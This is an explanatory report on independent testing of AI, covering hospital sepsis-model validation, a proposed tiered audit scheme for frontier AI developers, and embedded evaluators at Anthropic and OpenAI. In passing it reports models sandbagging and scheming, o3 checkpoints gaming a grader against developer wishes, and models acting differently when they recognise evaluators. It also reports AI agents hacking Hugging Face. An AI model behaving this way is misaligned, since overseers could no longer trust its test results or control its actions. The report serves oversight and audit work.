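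Once staff can see the alerts, accuracy alone becomes a misleading measure. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Because these are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, ordering them can help make the alert look correct. The hospital should therefore also record deaths, the time until patients receive antibiotics, and how many patients without sepsis receive them. Comparing wards that start using the model at different times would be more convincing than a before-and-after count.

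Drift is a gradual or sudden loss of accuracy as patients, staff or equipment change. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes a sepsis algorithm that became much less accurate as the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC every week to look for drift and found none. A hospital could use a weekly calculation like this as an alarm by deciding in advance how far accuracy may fall before someone must investigate. It should also track the daily number of alerts, because a sudden jump can be seen immediately, while diagnoses take longer to confirm.

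Overall figures can hide poor performance in some groups. Tuttle and colleagues found similar accuracy across races and between men and women, but the AUC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. About a third of the older patients without sepsis set off a false alarm. In Dutta and colleagues' trial, the model also did worse in intensive care than in the emergency department. A hospital could respond by setting different thresholds or by limiting the alerts to the places where they help.

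Finally, a named person other than the manager who championed the model needs the authority to switch it off. The University of Michigan's hospital switched its model off in April 2020, when the pandemic caused spurious alerts, as Finlayson and colleagues described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. The person with this authority also needs a fallback, such as routine screening by nurses. Without one, the model becomes harder to switch off the longer staff rely on its alerts. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently because the four health systems already depended on them for patient care.

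### US rules on local testing

US hospitals do most testing of deployed AI tools by choice. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance that asks hospitals to validate AI tools locally and keep monitoring them. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, will require providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data after release.

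The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in 2022 guidance that software that alerts staff to sepsis is a medical device. Such devices generally need the agency's permission before sale, but hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's first version, which did not have it. In May 2026 a competitor, Bayesian Health, announced the first FDA clearance for a continuous AI sepsis monitor, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. Clearance means that the FDA has examined the company's evidence, but the agency does not test the product at each hospital that buys it.

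Federal disclosure rules are getting weaker. Since January 2025, developers of certified record software have had to manage the risks of each predictive tool they supply and give users 31 facts about it, including its training data, validation and known limits. In October 2026 the health department's technology office, ONC, removed both duties, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The change takes effect around the end of the year under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The whole package, most of which has nothing to do with AI, is expected to cut compliance costs by $1.55 billion, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

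Disclosure alone would not have protected hospitals from the first sepsis model, since Epic's own information sheet gave the higher accuracy figures. But the Michigan researchers could explain the gap because they knew how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic may keep telling its customers such details voluntarily. If other developers do not, hospitals will find it harder to work out why a tool is failing.

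### Hospitals, vendors or shared laboratories

Hospitals are well placed to test these models because they have the patients, do not depend on the vendor's approval, and face some of the consequences when an alert fails. But the hospitals in the published studies are mostly large academic centres with their own data scientists. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 61% of US hospitals using predictive models in a 2023 survey had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. Richer hospitals were more likely to run these checks.

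Small hospitals also have too few sepsis cases to detect drift, whatever their budget. The two smallest in Dutta and colleagues' trial had 102 cases between them in 24 weeks, or about two a week each.

Epic could do much of this work, since it supplies the same software to hundreds of hospitals and in 2024 released free tools that help them test models. These tools make local checks cheaper. But if every hospital relies on Epic's tools and definitions, they may all miss the same fault, as Epic's own tests did.

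In a December 2023 *JAMA* article, researchers, industry figures and federal officials proposed a third option, a national network of shared health AI assurance laboratories. The laboratories would test models on data from many hospitals, publish the results and help smaller hospitals with monitoring. The Coalition for Health AI, whose leaders had helped write the proposal, then set out to certify such laboratories.

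Critics soon questioned the laboratories' independence. The likely hosts were large academic health systems, some of which develop and sell AI, and the coalition's members included Microsoft and Google. In 2024 several Republican members of Congress warned the FDA that established companies and hospitals could end up judging their smaller competitors. Suchi Saria, who co-wrote the proposal, founded Bayesian Health, which competes with Epic in sepsis prediction. Her co-author John Halamka ran Mayo Clinic Platform, a data and AI business. The coalition responded with draft certification rules that would require laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest.

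Disclosure is a weak remedy here, because a small hospital that learns of a conflict of interest may have no other laboratory to use. It would be safer to bar a laboratory from testing products made by its owners or their direct competitors, since an owner benefits when its own tool passes or a rival's fails. Vendors also should not choose and pay the laboratory, the way factories in Gujarat chose and paid their pollution auditors.

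Even a fully independent laboratory could do only part of the testing. One competent laboratory could have found in 2018, before hundreds of hospitals switched the first model on, that it relied on doctors' orders, which was a flaw at every hospital. But no central laboratory could have worked out that one health system should set its threshold at 14 and another at 37, because that takes local data. Small hospitals would have to pool their data with similar neighbours to have enough cases.

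## AI Assurance Levels, a proposal for auditing frontier developers

The Michigan researchers used their own hospital's records to find the fault in Epic's sepsis model. But much of the evidence about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, never leaves those companies. It includes unreleased models, internal test results, security arrangements and managers' reasons for approving a release. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), that would give outsiders access to this evidence.

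Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Its premise is that AI companies should not be left to judge the safety of their own systems, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI is a think tank that runs pilot audits but does not plan to become a regular auditor, Brundage explained in *The Launch of AVERI*.

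The proposal covers developers whose systems are at most a year behind the best available. Auditors would check each developer's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

An assurance level describes how confident readers can be in an auditor's conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor working at the third level could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

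### From a three-week test to continuous verification

The costs below are rough estimates that Brundage and colleagues call very uncertain. They give one cost figure for the top two levels, and their dates for those levels assume large investments soon.

| Level | Duration | What auditors may see | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
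| AAL-2: moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | All models and training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and physical sites at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

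At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, try to get past the system's safeguards, read what the company gives them and interview key staff. After three weeks, they might conclude that they found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such an audit can reveal abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It will miss abilities that take unusual skill to elicit and models that nobody mentioned, because the auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at this level.

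At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They also look for sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance during a test. They compare release checklists and decision records with what staff tell them. They would typically conclude that they reproduced the company's results and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. These checks can expose careless work and selective reporting. But the auditors still assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run.

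At AAL-3, auditors follow the company for years and review training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen. They also track how the company uses its computing power, because heavy unexplained use could mean a secret training run. They could then say that the company has done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. They should detect most concealment, but could still miss sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several parties.

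An AAL-4 audit assumes that the company has the money and the will to cheat. Auditors would verify the hardware, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, arrive unannounced and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Other specialists would attack the monitoring system to find its weaknesses. The auditors could then confirm that the company had obeyed limits on training a model for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. They could still miss a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. The idea comes partly from arms control, and it could be used to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

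Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing, so the dates in the table are more like goals than forecasts. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss the technical foundations for this kind of verification, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

### Stricter independence as trust falls

An AAL-1 audit needs only one organisation or a small team, which must disclose its conflicts of interest. An AAL-2 auditor must be accredited, have varied sources of income, and disclose the terms of its engagement. People must wait out a cooling-off period before moving between the auditor and the company.

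At AAL-3, several accredited auditors take part, and they must be paid by someone other than the audited company. An oversight body reads their unredacted reports and can inspect their work. For AAL-4, the proposal's summary table calls for several independently selected teams that share no dependencies, although the detailed description allows a single lead auditor with subcontractors. Governments would probably have to take part to give the audit legitimacy, enforce its results and provide access to national security information.

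The rules are stricter at higher levels because those levels aim to catch deception as well as error. An auditor looking for honest mistakes can start from the company's records, since the staff have little reason to falsify them. An auditor looking for fraud must also find out what is missing from the records, which requires much wider access. The auditor's independence also matters more, because a company willing to hide a problem may try to influence the auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the level to depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do and how strongly the company is tempted to cut corners.

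An illustration shows how these two factors combine. Suppose that AAL-3 costs $4 million more than AAL-2. There is a 10% chance that the company has made a serious honest mistake, which AAL-2 would catch 70% of the time and AAL-3 80%. There is also a 2% chance that the company is hiding a serious problem, which AAL-2 would always miss and AAL-3 would catch half the time. The stricter audit raises the chance of catching a serious problem by

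0.10 × (0.80 − 0.70) + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.02.

The extra cost is therefore justified if an undetected problem would cause more than $200 million in harm. If fierce competition raises the chance of concealment to 6%, the gain doubles to 0.04 and the threshold falls to $100 million.

The scheme's weak point is that it requires financial independence only at AAL-3. At the two levels the proposal recommends for now, a company may still choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. Brundage and colleagues recognise the danger and call for progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026. But someone else could choose the auditor even for a three-week audit. Brundage has since suggested a pooled industry fund, or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Either could apply at AAL-1, without waiting for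 the technology that AAL-3 needs.

### Why the whole company is audited

A developer usually runs many versions of its models at once, including the public product, research models, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions. Auditors might test the public chatbot thoroughly and correctly conclude that it is well controlled, while the company's engineers use a version with fewer filters that can change the company's own code. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of treating the finding about the chatbot as a finding about the company.

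They therefore want the lead auditor to examine the company's AI systems, computing hardware and governance together, because findings about one can cast doubt on findings about the others. If the hardware did more work than the listed models can explain, there may be an unlisted model. If staff describe rushed approvals, the test reports behind those approvals deserve less trust. Brundage defended this shift from auditing models to auditing organisations in an April 2026 interview (Rozenshtein and Brundage, *Scaling Laws*, 2026).

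The case for auditing the whole company is strong, but auditors have little practice at it. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. A wider scope also makes it more likely that a small team will examine something superficially.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also wants auditors to examine how a model was trained. In July 2026 it argued that a model may begin to scheme (pursue hidden goals while appearing cooperative) partway through training. Later training could then hide the scheming without removing it, so a test of the finished model would miss it. As MINT Research describes the plan, outsiders would first test intermediate versions of the model, then examine the training data and rewards, and finally review how the developer responded to warning signs.

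Apollo has some evidence that behaviour can change a lot during training. It studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a run without safety training. In a scenario about breaking a promise, a late version did what the grader would reward, against the developer's wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. This evidence comes from a single scenario and does not show that safety training would have hidden the behaviour. But AAL-1 already gives auditors several versions of a model, so they could begin studying such changes now. Apollo also expects the assessments to run alongside training without delaying a release.

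### How often to review

An accurate audit can go out of date within days if the company changes its system. Brundage and colleagues therefore match the frequency of review to the speed of change:

| What changes | Examples | When auditors review it |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Governance, safety culture, security practices | Once or twice a year |
| At particular moments | Training runs, releases, serious incidents | When the event happens |
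| Constantly | Model behaviour, settings, patterns of use | Through continuous automated monitoring |

Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If the company then let the model use a new tool, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed the change. A rule like this would have applied to the change to MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX.

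In AI, there is no agreed way to decide which changes matter. Monitoring can help, but ordinary variation makes small changes hard to interpret. Suppose auditors send a model 1,000 fresh harmful requests each week and it normally answers 2% of them. The weekly count will usually vary between about 11 and 29 by chance. A rise from 20 to 25 means little, but a rise to 40 should trigger an investigation. Auditors and companies could agree on a threshold in advance, which would make disputes less likely when a popular product is at stake.

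AAL-1 involves little continuous monitoring, so auditors depend largely on the company to tell them about changes. Automated tools that look for changes in a model from outside exist, but they are at an early stage.

### Who checks the auditors

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, sets standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body to supervise AI auditors. It could pay more than a government agency and so compete for experts. A government would approve its standards. The body could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, and could fine careless auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Many board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments could appoint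 them, to keep any single industry or government from controlling the body.

The accreditation programme would offer a basic certificate and specialist certificates in subjects such as biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work. University researchers could train as auditors, which would increase the number of auditors who do not depend on AI companies.

Experts are scarce and many own shares in AI companies, so the proposal bars only lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under review. The rest of the team must disclose theirs. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor that earned all its income equally from frontier developers would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI auditors may need a higher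 limit or other kinds of business.

Auditors also need legal protection, because a company could sue over an honest report that lowers its share price. Without that protection, a small auditor might refuse to audit the most dangerous systems. The proposal would protect auditors who follow good practice, as long as this does not leave harms for which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable.

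This supervision will take years to build. Until then, Brundage and colleagues would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, and on governments requiring audits before buying AI for uses such as health and defence.

### No rule for choosing the level

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest that a company could count as leading if, in the past year, it built a system within three months of the best at the time. They do not say which risks would require AAL-3 or AAL-4. They consider it unrealistic to be more specific so early, and leave that decision to the institutions they propose.

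Under the proposal, a company that discovers its new model could help someone build a biological weapon would have no duty to move to a higher level. Caution about untried levels is reasonable, but a regulator could borrow the worst-consequence rule from IEC 61508 and require AAL-3 for any model whose failure or misuse could kill very many people. Until AAL-3 is achievable, the regulator could require AAL-2 with an auditor that the company did not choose.

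The definition of frontier AI creates another gap, because a model no longer counts as frontier once it falls more than a year behind its rivals, although it is no less dangerous than before. Brundage and colleagues focus on the newest systems because people understand them least. They accept that a specialised model could be dangerous despite poor general abilities, and suggest that separate thresholds for particular risks could cover these models. They also leave out most of the problems with models that anyone can download.

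### Cost and the shortage of auditors

One recent investigation suggests that the cost estimates may be too low. In August 2026, METR published its findings on an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. METR's team spent roughly $400,000 on using AI to read them, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). This computing cost alone is within the estimated range for an entire AAL-1 audit. The team also worried about whether the AI's readings of the transcripts were reliable.

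This is only one indication of cost, because investigating an incident differs from a routine audit. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, but acknowledge that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving. They also say the cost might deter some small companies from launching a product. Large developers have much less reason to object to the cost. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million audit would cost about 0.2% of revenue.

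Before Illinois passed the law, NetChoice (2026), a trade association, told legislators that the auditors the law required did not exist. It said that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods, so audits would become "theater". It asked the state to remove the requirement, or at least commission a study first. NetChoice opposes the law on behalf of business, but Brundage and colleagues agree that there are no sufficiently detailed and widely accepted criteria. If nobody was accrediting auditors in May 2026, nobody could yet carry out a complete AAL-2 audit, which requires an accredited auditor. In that case, Brundage and colleagues' date of early to mid-2026 was too optimistic by their own definition.

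To address the shortage of auditors, they propose starting with the lower levels, which they think existing evaluators and university researchers could largely cover, and raising standards as the field grows. This is more persuasive than waiting, because auditors, like the EU's certifiers, need customers to gain experience. But a fixed legal deadline could reward firms that produce cheap reports quickly, so legislators should set minimum standards before the first audits are due.

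A lack of expertise may limit audits more than a lack of money. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), he says that a million documents are as useless as none if auditors cannot talk to the staff. The proposal includes interviews at every assurance level and, at the higher levels, suggests placing auditors inside the company, as Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September 2026. Chiodo and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards warn that such auditors may befriend the people they are supposed to criticise. Rotating auditors between companies would reduce this risk, but each new auditor would need time to learn how the company works.

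### Keeping both sides' secrets

Developers worry that auditors could leak their models, and auditors worry that developers could train models on their test questions. If a model has already seen the questions, its score is only partly trustworthy (Google DeepMind, 2026). In August 2026, AVERI, Google and several partners published a pilot that addresses both concerns, described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026).

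The test took place in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts data in its memory so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The enclave first issued a signed fingerprint of its software, which Google and AVERI could compare with the software they had agreed to use. Google then supplied its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model, and AVERI supplied private questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests. The enclave ran only code that both had approved, and only AVERI could read the detailed results. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions.

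Each side may also want to hide parts of its code, so the method limits hidden code to a list of operations that cannot send data out. But in the pilot, some of Google's code could not be checked in this way, and AVERI accepted that. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint, according to MINT Research. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent, although the method is meant to make such trust unnecessary.

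The pilot was also small. It used the cheapest model in its family, which fit on a single chip, and the partners published no safety score. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, while legal agreements and code review took most of the effort. The pilot still improved on a 2024 trial, which used the old GPT-2 model and five rows of test data.

An enclave can protect a model and a set of questions, but it cannot hide a security plan from an auditor who has to read it. For such documents, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises, use monitored laptops and divide the most sensitive material among themselves. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under similar controls, which weakens the argument that confidentiality rules out deep access. Military or weapons-related information is a harder case, and auditors may need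 government clearance to see it.

AVERI took no payment for the pilot and refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives. It does accept free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind. This makes AVERI much less dependent on them than a fee would, but a developer could still withdraw the benefit.

### When a clean audit misleads

A model may behave better when it recognises an evaluator. According to Krywko, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported in August 2026 that leading models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. An AAL-1 audit relies heavily on testing how a model behaves. AAL-2 auditors would also look inside the model for signs of deliberate underperformance, but no known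 method reliably finds all of it.

The public may also read too much into a favourable report. Brundage and colleagues point to financial auditing, where people often believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less. They want every report to state its level, scope and exclusions, and an auditor to confirm that the public summary is fair. These rules would help careful readers, but a company could still advertise that it had "passed an independent audit" without mentioning that it lasted three weeks and covered one product.

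Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe, and wants audits that can change what companies do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Brundage and colleagues agree that audits cannot replace regulation or a company's own safety work. Under their proposal, auditors recommend remedies and the board receives the full report, but the auditors cannot stop a release. AI auditors could apply bank supervisors' idea of effective challenge by listing which of their earlier recommendations the company had carried out. The public would also learn more from this list than from a statement that the company had been audited.

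## Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside reviewers work in their offices. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested a nearly finished model for a few weeks or read documents the company sent them. The agreements followed the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face; no risk score triggered them. Each company chose its own reviewers and negotiated its own terms. The audit levels that Brundage and colleagues had proposed that January were still mostly a plan.

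### Tests in the last weeks before release

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the testers for o3, released in April 2025, included the UK and US government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security company Pattern Labs. The testers received early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the versions OpenAI was considering for release.

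METR had little time to test o3 and expected that more effort would have drawn higher scores from the model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Short tests of this kind tend to make a model look safer than it is, because testers find fewer of its dangerous abilities.

More time would not solve every problem. The evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that companies use new models internally long before release, so a model could do serious harm before any outsider has seen it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo traces the Hugging Face incident to a much earlier stage of development and concludes that no test of a final version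 could have caught it. Apollo gains from this argument because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator, but METR had already argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not enough.

### Reading the company's own case for safety

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), its first report on whether its models might act against people's wishes and contribute to a catastrophe. Two other employees and METR reviewed the report. METR read unredacted drafts and internal documents, sent written questions and interviewed key staff. It also drew on its earlier measurements of what Claude, Anthropic's model, could do. But most of the evidence came from Anthropic, so METR mainly checked whether the company's conclusions followed from that evidence.

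Anthropic revised its next sabotage risk report, on Claude Opus 4.6, while METR was reviewing it. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions, with an appendix on how the two differed. METR had the unredacted text, so its second review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), could also cover what Anthropic had cut from the public version.

Two months later, METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded, partly from a survey of 16 staff, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development (R&D). The review found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

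Anthropic had the right to veto or redact at least one of these reviews, which METR published in October 2026, but did neither. A reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a finding in advance, and outsiders would not know.

### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a different procedure, which METR tried in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. Finally, METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft one week before publication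 and could comment on it, but had no right to approve it.

This gave METR more control over its text, but the companies kept a good deal of influence. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company did, just as they cannot tell why a New York employer has posted no bias audit. METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

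METR also admits that its need for good working relationships affected the work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but the admission is valuable because it comes from a non-profit that none of the four companies controls.

METR assessed each company over a period of time, whether or not it was about to launch a product. METR (2026) considers this a much more promising way to find misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions) than testing before release.

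### METR's team at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started with a team from METR. The six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace, and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

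*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR will publish its results and that Anthropic cannot veto them. The company may still require narrow redactions of sensitive material. It keeps some information private because attackers could use it or because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power.

Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

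Anthropic says that an evaluator should own no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it. Accenture can pass that test if only the size of the payments counts. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Financial auditors start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of their revenue. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use Claude, so a damaging report on Claude would hurt its own sales. It set up a group with Anthropic for this work in December 2025.

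Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation and has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Companies rarely criticise their own arrangements like this. Without waiting for other companies to join a pooled fund, Anthropic could let someone else choose the evaluator it pays.

### Four assessors with set tasks at OpenAI

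OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September 2026. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The account of the tasks below is based on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | Task | Known terms |
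|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards; later, assess its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the second task is only a preliminary agreement |
| Transluce | Judge the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks, starting in early December |
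| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings public |

These arrangements are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can use a handful of models, read selected internal tests and examine many records of earlier runs. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

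Transluce has some protection against an unreasonable refusal, because it may publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. This arrangement resembles internal audit, which also reports to the board.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will have access to at least one such model. If that model deceives its testers more often than any released model does, the board committee can learn of it but the public cannot.

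Apollo may publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. For example, if an engineer mentions that the team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it makes an employee's warning much less useful when the company keeps no record of what happened.

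Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about management is unlikely to raise it under those conditions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

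OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concluded that the company had not kept Altman's promise.

Narrow tasks can produce clearer answers. Apollo will assess four specific claims, one of which is that models have not tried to subvert oversight during internal use. Readers will be able to see whether Apollo supports each claim, while six people with access to a whole company could spend months without reaching a definite answer. But OpenAI helped choose the claims, so a serious problem may fall outside all of them.

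Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy than to outside review. It helps OpenAI's researchers debug and improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Under the bank supervisors' rule that validators should have no part in developing a model, Goodfire could not judge any model it had helped to fix.

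### Control over the reviewers

The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with METR and OpenAI's pilots.

| Question | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | No single task announced; broad access to internal tools | Agreed with OpenAI for each assessor; OpenAI decides on further access |
| Who pays? | METR has long refused fees from developers for evaluations; Anthropic supplies equipment and space | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing costs, equipment and space |
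| Who may publish? | METR, subject to narrow redactions but no veto | The assessors, subject to redactions and possible delays |
| Who can end it? | Anthropic can withdraw access | The pilots have fixed tasks or terms; any extension needs OpenAI's consent |

Anthropic's arrangement gives reviewers more independence than OpenAI's on scope and publication. The two are similar on payment, at least for the non-profit evaluators. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need a developer's money to survive.

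Both companies can end the access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR therefore cannot be a meaningful check, since Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. This slightly overstates the case. Anthropic announced the arrangement publicly, so expelling METR after a critical report would draw attention to the report. The threat of bad publicity constrains a company that wants customers and regulators to trust it, but it does much less to prevent smaller steps, such as answering slowly or waiting a while and then declining to renew a team's access.

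### What METR learned from unpublished evidence

In August 2026 Anthropic published its second company-wide risk report, a 186-page document that raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report includes Claude's review of the assessment (Anthropic's *Risk Report*, 2026), which is far from independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

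METR's review appeared on 20 October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers had started before the new arrangement and worked only from the internal version of the report, so the review was fairly light. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July.

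They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training. Good training might also keep a more capable successor safe, but an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe weakens with each improvement. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

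After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They had no special tools and ran no new tests, so access to those examples alone changed their view.

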